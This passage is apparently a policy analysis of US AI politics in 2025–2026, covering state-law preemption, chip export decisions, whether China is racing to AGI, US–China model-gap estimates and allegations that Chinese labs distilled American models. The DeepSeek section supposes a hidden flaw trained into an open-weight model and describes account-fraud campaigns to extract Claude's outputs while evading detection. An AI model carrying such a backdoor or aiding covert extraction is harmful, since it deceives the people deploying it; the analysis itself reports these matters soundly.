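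Trump cited "a race with adversaries for supremacy", though he did not name China. He also gave reasons that the companies had given, such as the burden that 50 sets of rules would place on start-ups. He added a reason of the administration's own, that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

Trump's executive order gave the labs less than they had asked for because, as TechTarget points out, an executive order cannot override a state law. The task force instead has to persuade judges that each law is already illegal. OpenAI had offered to accept tests in return for relief from state laws, but Trump tried to give every company that relief without requiring any tests.

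In 2026 some members of Congress were working on a deal to preempt state AI laws in exchange for federal rules. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

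Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state laws but also give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft was competing for attention with dozens of other AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). If it became law, the companies would get the preemption they wanted, but the federal government could also block their releases, a power most of them had never asked for.

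### Chips

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing Biden's diffusion rule, which was due to take effect two days later. OpenAI and Microsoft got more than they had asked for, since they had only wanted the rule loosened for friendly countries. Anthropic had wanted it tightened.

Anthropic at first seemed to be getting the policy it wanted on chip sales to China. In March it asked for a ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits, and in April the government stopped the sales by requiring a licence. The government reversed that decision in July. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed Trump's mind. Huang used the familiar argument that China should depend on American chips. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then said he wanted Chinese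 developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

Security experts, including former officials from Trump's first term, protested in a letter to Lutnick. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reports that Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in Biden's White House, objected that the sales threatened American dominance "all in favor of one chipmaker's near-term profits". About a week after the reversal, the White House wrote in its AI Action Plan that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security.

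Lutnick's remark offended Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, and China's internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia's chips, according to Phenomenal World. Trump nevertheless agreed in December to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. The US government would take 25% of the revenue, up from the 15% Nvidia had agreed to give it on the H20, which gave the government its own financial reason to approve the sales.

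Anthropic's side has had more success in Congress. The House passed a bill on remote access to chips a few weeks after Trump's decision on the H200. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. But neither bill had become law by May 2026, and Trump, who favours the sales, could veto either one.

### What the administration already wanted

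The companies got what they wanted most easily on data centres. The White House used the plan to call for new exclusions from environmental review, faster handling of large projects and the use of federal land. The Energy Department had picked four of its own sites for data centres by the end of July 2025. However, the federal government controls only part of the process. Trump told his advisers in his December order not to propose overriding state laws on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Local opposition also kept growing in 2026.

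The government also became a customer. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. At that price, the main benefit to the companies was the chance to make the government dependent on their products. Supplying the government did not guarantee good relations with it, and by March 2026 Anthropic was suing the Defense Department.

To promote exports, the White House (2025) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. The department would invite groups of companies to propose packages of chips, models and software, then help the selected groups find government finance and close deals abroad. The department launched the programme in October and asked industry how it should work. The White House offered the packages to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance". It asked only that deals meet security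 requirements and, as with the UAE's chip rules a year later, did not require buyers to accept democratic principles.

To meet the labs' requests on open weights, the government mostly had to leave developers alone, and it did. The White House wrote in the plan that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, which is close to Meta's argument. It left each developer to decide whether to publish. The industry's July 2026 letter shows that its signatories did not consider the question settled.

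### Testing and lab security

Anthropic wanted the government to test models, and thought developers should also have to test their own if there was evidence of critical risks. The White House gave the job of testing to CAISI, working "in partnership with frontier AI developers". CAISI is the former AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed in June 2025 and made the industry's main point of contact in government. That role resembles the single "front door" to the government that OpenAI requested. CAISI published tests of DeepSeek's models that September.

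*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) reports that Anthropic also told the White House that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". Under the plan, the Defense Department, CAISI and other agencies were to work with the labs against hackers and disloyal employees, but the labs did not have to meet any security standard. In 2026 much of Washington's attention moved from stolen weights to distillation.

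Testing before release remained voluntary in 2026. Trump postponed an order on AI oversight in May, but the June order against Anthropic showed that the government did not need a testing law to stop a model. Other labs, having seen a competitor lose its main product, have a strong reason to volunteer for testing. The Senate's September draft would give the federal government explicit power to block unsafe models, which is closer to what Amodei wants than anything in the 2025 plan.

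### Comparing the comments with the plan

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the plan, said it "reads like the wish list for Silicon Valley's big A.I. firms". Lehane welcomed it, writing that it would "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation for everyone, everywhere".

The final count of comments on the AI Action Plan was 10,068, higher than early counts such as the one in Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). The Institute for Progress found in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) that 93% of the comments came from individuals. About 95% of those dealt with copyright, and most were short and hostile to AI. Copyright was not the main subject of the plan, even though most comments were about it.

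The institute also used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions most likely to contain serious proposals, nearly all from organisations. Of these recommendations, 1,129 were about infrastructure, 721 about security, 476 about government procurement, 194 about export controls and 156 about open-source AI. Most of those on export controls were for stronger or more effective controls, and some named the H20. The plan's section on chips fits that majority view well, but Trump's decisions on the H20 and H200 went against it.

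IAPP compared about 755 organisations' comments with the finished plan. It found that the White House had taken up several common requests, including investment in data centres and energy, training for workers, and collaboration between government and industry. The plan also called for action against "woke AI", which few organisations had requested, and went further than the comments on chip manufacturing, export controls and military use. The White House left out copyright, so neither OpenAI nor the artists who opposed it got what they had asked for. It also left out a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, although all three subjects were common in the comments.

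*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares the topics in letters from individuals, academics, companies and others with those in the White House plan, using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together. It concludes that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and that individuals' worries about AI's effects on their lives were less prominent. This is useful evidence about what the White House chose to discuss, but the plan can cover the same topic as a letter without taking the same position. Google and Anthropic both wrote about export controls, so a plan that covers export controls resembles both submissions, whatever policy it proposes.

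Dinesh compared the plan with seven companies' comments, matching specific proposals rather than topics. His best example is Meta's request for a nationwide permit for data centres and easier approval under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which covers building in wetlands and other waters. The White House told agencies to explore a nationwide section 404 permit for data centres. The plan also includes the "categorical exclusions" from environmental review that OpenAI asked for.

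Such details are harder to explain by a general sympathy for business. But Dinesh read 7 of the 10,068 submissions, so he cannot show that nobody else made the same proposals. The Institute for Progress found that wider use of categorical exclusions, which OpenAI proposed, was a common theme among the recommendations on infrastructure. Dinesh also argues that Meta probably shaped the section on open models, because no other top AI company discussed them. However, Carvão and colleagues found that IBM made a strong case for open weights, and Just Security reports that three think tanks wanted America to stay at the frontier of open models so that Chinese models would not spread "authoritarian values".

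His legal argument is even weaker. He infers that the similarities cannot be a coincidence because agencies making rules must consider the comments they receive. But the plan was not a rule, and agencies don't have to agree with the comments they consider.

### What adoption proves

In many cases the administration had made up its mind before it read the comments. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI and declared a national energy emergency. Vice President Vance attacked "onerous regulation" of AI in Paris on 11 February, more than a month before the comment period closed. Two days before it closed, Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that officials had already made beating China a major priority. The companies knew this, and Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) found that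 some of the most common themes in their submissions matched the administration's positions. The comments and the plan therefore resemble each other partly because the companies were copying the White House.

Many requests also had supporters who would gain nothing from a lab's success. University researchers wanted open models they could study, and the Institute for Progress, which sells no AI models, supports chip controls. Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, a statement by a consumer group, calls the plan a "handout" to powerful technology companies but grants that experts' advice on testing and interpretability also reached the White House. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, also found many respondents' recommendations in the plan.

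Preemption is a more plausible case of industry influence, because its strongest supporters were companies and their investors. Carvão and colleagues found that Meta, Google and several venture capital firms supported it, while civil society groups tended to welcome experiments by the states. The White House kept pursuing preemption after the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. But Trump's advisers, some of whom came from those same venture capital firms and technology companies, were already hostile to AI regulation, so they may not have needed lobbyists to persuade them.

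The H20 chip is the most convincing case of a company influencing policy, because the government changed its mind after Nvidia's chief executive spoke to the president. The request was not in the March submissions. According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company then dared to suggest that China should get leading American AI hardware. Nvidia's lobbying spending in 2025 was 388% higher than at the same point a year earlier, and OpenAI's was 44% higher, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Another possible explanation for the reversal is that Trump, who was negotiating with Beijing over trade and rare earths at the time, wanted something to offer.

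The companies' public comments are a poor guide to how much influence they had, because a company that can talk to the president has little need to persuade the government in writing. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that companies cited significantly less evidence in their comments on AI than most other groups did, and that their sources were mainly websites. It also notes that the industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

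The China argument alone cannot explain the results either, because Trump could have approved or refused the H20 sales and still believed the US was in a race with China.

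## Whether China is racing to build AGI

When American executives and officials talk about a race with China, they can mean that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, that the Chinese state is, or that China wants the economic and military benefits of AI in general. Hardly anyone disputes that China wants those benefits, since the government said so in its 2017 plan. Good evidence also shows that some Chinese companies want AGI. People mostly disagree about whether the state is trying to build it. This matters because some versions of the labs' argument, beginning with Altman's warning in 2017, depend on there being a government programme to build AGI.

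### What Chinese companies want

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they aim to build AGI, as even Transformer acknowledges. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, began in 2019 as a project of Tsinghua University researchers and was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre.

Such statements are easy to make and help a company attract investors and staff. The models these companies build are better evidence of their goals. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. A company that wanted only a cheap model for chatbots and factories would have had little reason to train one so large.

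Chinese labs also spend much of their effort on finding customers. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin's analysis for the Asia Society, reports that Z.ai gets more than 60% of its revenue from installing models on clients' own machines, and that another lab, MiniMax, gets about 70% from selling access to its models abroad. Having paying customers doesn't distinguish them from OpenAI or Anthropic, which also sell AI services while working towards something more powerful.

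Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. The usual approach in Silicon Valley is to train language models with ever more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that this will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. Some of China's work on robots could therefore also be a different route to AGI, even though it looks like evidence of purely practical aims.

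### What the government has published

The Chinese government's AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the 2015 Internet+ programme, it aims to spread a technology through as many industries as possible. Its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only as something whose "development paths" China will explore. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it may refer to something more modest than what Altman or Amodei has in mind.

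Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. He sees AI+ as continuing the Party's vision of AI from six years ago. China's main economic planning agency took a similar view in the *People's Daily*, where it compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

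The absence of AGI from AI+ is only limited evidence that China is not racing to build it, because a government might not put its plans for frontier research in a programme for adopting AI. The Five-Year Plan is better evidence because it sets priorities for the whole country. A government that believed AGI would decide the balance of power would probably have given it more than a cautious phrase in that plan.

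### Chips and money

Beijing's handling of chips fits Sheehan's reading. China has perhaps a tenth of America's computing power, so if Beijing wanted AGI quickly, it would have good reason to pool the country's chips in one or two labs. Transformer finds no concerted effort to do this, and the labs still compete with one another for customers.

Beijing has restricted Chinese labs' access even to chips that Washington would let them buy. It required companies to get its permission before buying Nvidia's H200, and Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had sold them none by the spring of 2026. A government that expected AGI within two or three years and wanted to build it first would have let its labs buy every chip available. Beijing seems to care more about independence from American suppliers than about speed, but it has not given up on frontier models.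 It allows companies to use Nvidia hardware abroad, and the White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

Investment figures also suggest that Chinese companies are spending much less on AI than American ones, though some comparisons overstate the gap. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has put into OpenAI, but Zhipu is one start-up and far from the largest Chinese investor in AI. Alibaba is a better comparison. It plans to invest about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of what each of the four big American companies planned to spend on average in 2026.

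Low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition if, as McGuire argues, the companies can't get the chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, partly because of Beijing's policy and partly because of the limits they face. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, he says of the labs' shortage of computing power, "They talk about it all the time." Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that it would make no sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale when they have fewer chips and less capital. She thinks spreading AI through the economy suits China better because it has strong industries, plenty of sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers.

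Chan and Ng's explanation somewhat supports Anthropic's position, because if a chip shortage is part of what keeps Chinese labs out of an all-out race to AGI, selling them more chips could bring them into it. Sheehan's explanation supports it less, because a Party that mainly wants economic growth might use extra chips to run more factory systems and chatbots. Both explanations could be true, and public evidence does not show which matters more.

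### Chip funds, the army and official statements

Anthropic, by contrast, describes the CCP in its May 2026 paper as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. It says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, including through a national chip fund. It also says that China's army has been buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for cyberattacks.

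This is good evidence that China wants power from AI, but none of it requires AGI. Chips also go into phones and cars, and an army can coordinate drones with models that already exist. The US military has used such models extensively. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper for an Austrian foreign-policy institute, describes how a Pentagon system running Anthropic's Claude helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours. Graylin cites reports that the planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude, because the military can take over a year to approve a new one.

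Späth nevertheless thinks that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because better models, more computing power and more talent will help decide which of them dominates the world. His military examples show that AI is already useful in war, but not that the contest is first-past-the-post. He also finds that open models keep catching up with the best closed ones within months, which makes it less clear what a country would gain by getting there first. JPMorganChase more cautiously describes America as betting on having the most capable models and China as betting on using AI widely, especially in physical systems.

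Two new models in 2026 could have changed Beijing's aims: Mythos Preview in April and Kimi K3 in July. Mythos certainly impressed people in China. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, whom Anthropic quotes, wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. But official statements since then have mostly been about American policy:

- In June, a state newspaper criticised Anthropic for advising Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue, in Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026).
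- In July, after K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping called for "openness" in AI development, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*
- On 14 September, the foreign ministry answered a new essay by Amodei, as reported in Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The ministry called the essay "fearmongering", according to Linford (2026), in *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook*, while China's spy chief warned of threats to Party rule.

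The foreign ministry's reply doesn't necessarily show that China refuses to give up a race to AGI, because Amodei's essay combined a call to slow AI development with measures against China. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he expected the measures to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, although he also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Any Chinese government would have objected to such measures, whatever it thought about AGI. Linford notes that Washington had also rejected the slowdown.

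None of these statements commits the state to building AGI. They don't rule out a secret programme, which Amodei fears, but such a programme would have to take chips from companies that already complain about having too few. That would probably be hard to hide for long.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between Chinese and American models is little evidence of what Beijing wants, but it affects how much Beijing's intentions matter. If Chinese labs were five years behind, even a determined state programme would be a distant concern. Labs a few months behind could give the government AI close to the world's best, even if it had never planned for AGI.

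In late 2022 some experts put the American lead at three years or more, according to Chow. Estimates from 2026 are much shorter and range from weeks to a year. CAISI (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measured the gap by testing models. Nathan Lambert made a less formal judgement in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, as did Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in an interview covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic联合创始人：中国AI落后西方半年 他们的模型太蠢了* (2026).

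| Source | Date in 2026 | China's lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graylin | Spring | 2 to 3 months | "Recent market data"; no method given |
| CAISI | May | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests in five fields |
| CAISI | July | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 compared with older American models |
| UK AISI | July | 4 to 7 months | Hacking tests of leading open models |
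| Interconnects | July | 3 to 5 months | Lambert's judgement just after K3's release |
| Council on Foreign Relations | July | 6 to 8 months | Chris McGuire's judgement after official tests of K3 |
| 凤凰网 | October | 6 to 12 months | Clark's judgement |

CAISI adapted its method from one that psychologists use to score exams. Each model gets an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when the two scores are equal and higher when ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI fitted these scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (sets of standard tasks). DeepSeek V4 scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old, and far below the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score implies a success rate of about 93% on tasks that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

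DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. They differed from CAISI's mainly because the two used different tests. CAISI also found DeepSeek V4 within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, partly because both models were close to full marks. But DeepSeek V4 scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79% on a set of abstract puzzles, 44% against 78% on rewriting software in another programming language, and about 32% against 71% on hacking. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made China look weak. Some of the tests are private, which stops outsiders from fully checking them but also makes it hard for a lab to train a model to pass them.

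Graylin's estimate of two to three months is close to DeepSeek's own figure. He writes that recent Chinese models were, at release, within a few per cent of the leading American ones, so he was probably relying on public benchmarks like those DeepSeek chose. His estimate supports his case against broad export controls, and he gives no method for it, so there is little reason to prefer it to CAISI's.

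Assessments of Kimi K3 disagreed in the same way in July. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and the newer Fable 5 on 12. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until five weeks earlier, which helps explain why Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 also beat Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. But in the British and American hacking tests a week later, K3 was well behind the best American models. Those tests didn't estimate the lag in months, and K3's overall hacking score was based only on the Chrome test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did worse on the hacking tests than on standard benchmarks.

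Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models also depend on which American models count. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at under two months in the spring, because Moonshot's K2.6 slightly outscored a two-month-old Anthropic model. But the commenter raised the estimate to about six months after accounting for Mythos, which Anthropic was already using internally in February. Unreleased models matter more for the balance of power than the ones customers can buy, but outsiders know less about them.

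The official figures all measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have reached now. UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 with American models from November 2025 and February 2026, and found that open models' lag in hacking had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025. But it warns that the shorter lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A Chinese lab could be five months behind by this measure and still need a year to match the best American model available at the time of the comparison.

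CAISI's six to eight months is the best-supported estimate of the gap in general ability, at least for the period before K3. Lambert may be right that K3 narrowed the gap, but he wrote before the official hacking results came out, while McGuire had seen them. More recent estimates do not suggest that the gap has closed. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. In July, Anthropic had stressed how rapidly Chinese rivals were closing the gap, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Clark's October estimate of a long lag makes the Chinese threat look less urgent, so he was not simply choosing the number that best supported tighter controls.

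### Which arguments need China to want AGI

Altman's 2017 request for public money depended on the claim that China had a state project to build AGI, and there is still no good public evidence of one. Any argument that America must skip safety tests because Beijing is rushing to build AGI first has the same weakness. If the state is not rushing, America's competitors are Chinese companies that are probably six months or more behind and short of chips. A few weeks of testing would not give them the lead, though a delay of many months might.

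A weaker version of Anthropic's case for chip controls holds even if Beijing isn't pursuing AGI today, as long as Chinese companies build very capable models and the state can use them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the CCP would "wake up" to AGI later. If a Chinese company built a model that could break into foreign networks, a government that judges technology by what it can do for the Party would surely want it. But Anthropic can't infer from AI+ or the chip fund that Beijing shares its belief in transformative AI by 2028. If Beijing doesn't, there may be more time for agreements and less need to treat every chip sale as an emergency.

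The argument for spreading American AI abroad doesn't depend on AGI. It also fits China's published plans better than the idea of an AGI race does, since those plans focus on adoption. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, but the administration still wants the world to use American technology. Meta's case for open weights doesn't depend on an AGI race either, because Chinese models are already popular with developers. But in these arguments China is mainly a commercial competitor with cheap products, and that is a poor reason to exempt American companies from safety rules.

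China is interested in military AI whatever it thinks about AGI, so the argument for keeping advanced chips from its army doesn't depend on AGI. But if American planners went to war with a 20-month-old model, a lead of six or eight months in the labs gave them little advantage. Jeffrey Ding's work on how slowly armies adopt new technology suggests that such a lead would often make little difference to China's military too.

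## DeepSeek, distillation and the claim of state control

In early 2025 the labs' main evidence that China was catching up was a single open-weight model, DeepSeek's R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. DeepSeek released it on 20 January, and a week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day.

Investors were reacting partly to the training cost of about $5.6 million that DeepSeek had published in its technical report on V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek calculated the number from about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It wrote that it had left out earlier research and experiments. The number also omits salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns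 Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls the number misleading because it excludes the true cost of data taken from American models. That is a fair objection to anyone who quoted $5.6 million as the full cost of R1, but DeepSeek had at least said that the number was partial.

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each took R1 as support for policies they already wanted. Lehane thought R1 was "at best on par with several US models" and mattered because it showed the American lead was narrowing. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the House committee on China, Clark (2025) estimated that R1 had "temporarily narrowed the lead" from 18 months to 6. He thought DeepSeek had since stalled because it lacked chips. It had released no major new model, and its attempts to train one on Huawei's chips had reportedly failed.

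Clark did not mention distillation in those answers. Five months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Both explanations may be true, but Anthropic used each to argue for export controls, treating any Chinese lag as evidence that the controls worked and any Chinese progress as evidence of copying.

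### Is DeepSeek state-controlled?

Lehane's March 2025 letter described DeepSeek as "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". Only the last claim was easy to verify. In that passage he linked only one outside source, a security test by the technology company Cisco that measured how readily R1 obeyed harmful requests, not who owned or funded DeepSeek.

DeepSeek was a private company when Lehane wrote his letter in March 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of and that had paid for its research. The evidence of state money is better for the Chinese industry as a whole. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China wrote that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned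 shareholders and subsidised computing power. They were describing the leading developers as a group, 20 months after Lehane's letter, so their statement makes a subsidy to DeepSeek plausible but doesn't show that DeepSeek depended on one when he wrote.

Lehane's claim about the law was better supported. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and DeepSeek's app stores users' data in China. The state could therefore demand what people type into the app. Lehane also wrote that DeepSeek used such data to train more capable systems "for the CCP's use", but he cited no source for this.

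Having the legal power to give a company orders is also different from running it. Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, and Anthropic obeyed, but nobody would call it state-controlled. Anthropic could, however, publish its objections and ask Congress for a fairer procedure, while a Chinese company would have little hope of resisting a secret order from the Party. Beijing also influences DeepSeek's business decisions. Chinese officials reportedly encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips before the failed training attempts that Clark described, though this pressure seems to have made DeepSeek's models worse.

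Military use is better documented than subsidies. Anthropic says China's army buys DeepSeek models, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) finds documented state use of both DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, mostly after R1's release. (SCSP is the privately funded successor to Eric Schmidt's national commission.) But an army can use an open-weight model without its developer's help, as Chinese military researchers did with Meta's Llama. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. Such help would be much stronger evidence of a close relationship, but the official spoke anonymously.

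Lehane also saw the Party's influence in R1's willingness to explain crimes such as identity fraud. Weak safety training is a simpler explanation. Anthropic asked an updated R1 and two Claude models 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. R1 refused 4, while the Claude models refused 13 and 12. Clark concluded that the R1 models did not create materially new national security risks.

Lehane compared DeepSeek with Huawei, arguing that Beijing could force either company to sabotage its products. He also expected China to pressure poorer countries into adopting DeepSeek's systems in return for infrastructure money. The committee chairmen added that a House committee had warned about Huawei in 2012, years before Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment in American phone networks.

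The comparison fits DeepSeek's app fairly well, since the app depends on servers that DeepSeek controls, but it fits the downloadable model less well. A hospital that runs R1 on its own machines does not have to send any data to China, and DeepSeek cannot alter that copy. But DeepSeek could have trained a hidden flaw into the model before releasing it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that such a flaw would be hard to trace because people adapt, rename and redistribute models. This risk is a good reason to test Chinese models before using them in a power station, whoever controls the developer.

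The chairmen also describe attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The model's free availability is enough to explain why the attacker used it. An American open-weight model with similar capabilities and weak safeguards would create the same danger.

### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation is cheaper than original training because the stronger model's developer has already done much of the expensive work. A lab starting from scratch must gather enormous amounts of text, pay for failed experiments and find good answers to difficult problems. A distiller can get those answers from a finished model, called the teacher.

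AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives the example of researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who built training data for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples, which they could reuse without querying OpenAI's models again.

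The teacher model can also grade answers, and Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude do this against set criteria. Such grades can guide reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful kinds more likely. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced examples of reasoning to train on. It also asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would be safe under Chinese censorship.

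But the distiller never receives the teacher's weights, or the experiments and engineering that produced them. It still needs a capable model of its own, and chips to train and run it. That model learns mainly the skills the distiller asks about. According to Asia Times, the White House acknowledged in its April 2026 memo that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

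### The accusations

OpenAI began complaining privately about distillation soon after R1 appeared, according to the Taipei Times (2026), although Lehane's cover letter discussed R1 without mentioning the practice. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and had found new ways to evade detection. Mahmood, who testified to the same committee in April, gives the subject of OpenAI's letter as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". With that subject, OpenAI presented a dispute about customers breaking their contracts as part of the contest between political systems.

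Anthropic published more detail on 23 February. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said account data matched specific DeepSeek researchers and the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said it caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting answers, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign that used almost 25,000 accounts over about six weeks.

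| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of computers and other tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and long tasks |

SCSP warns that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. Readers also can't tell from the counts which lab depended most on distillation. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, but it may have used other companies' models more heavily. A few good examples can also be useful, as the Shanghai project shows.

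The White House took up the complaint on 23 April. In a memo to government departments, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major American response to the companies' complaints.

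In July Kratsios accused Moonshot by name of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed. Customers could use Fable 5 only from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had other access, it had about 18 days to use Fable. That is enough time to collect many answers for the last stage of training, but hardly enough to train a model as large as K3 from the start.

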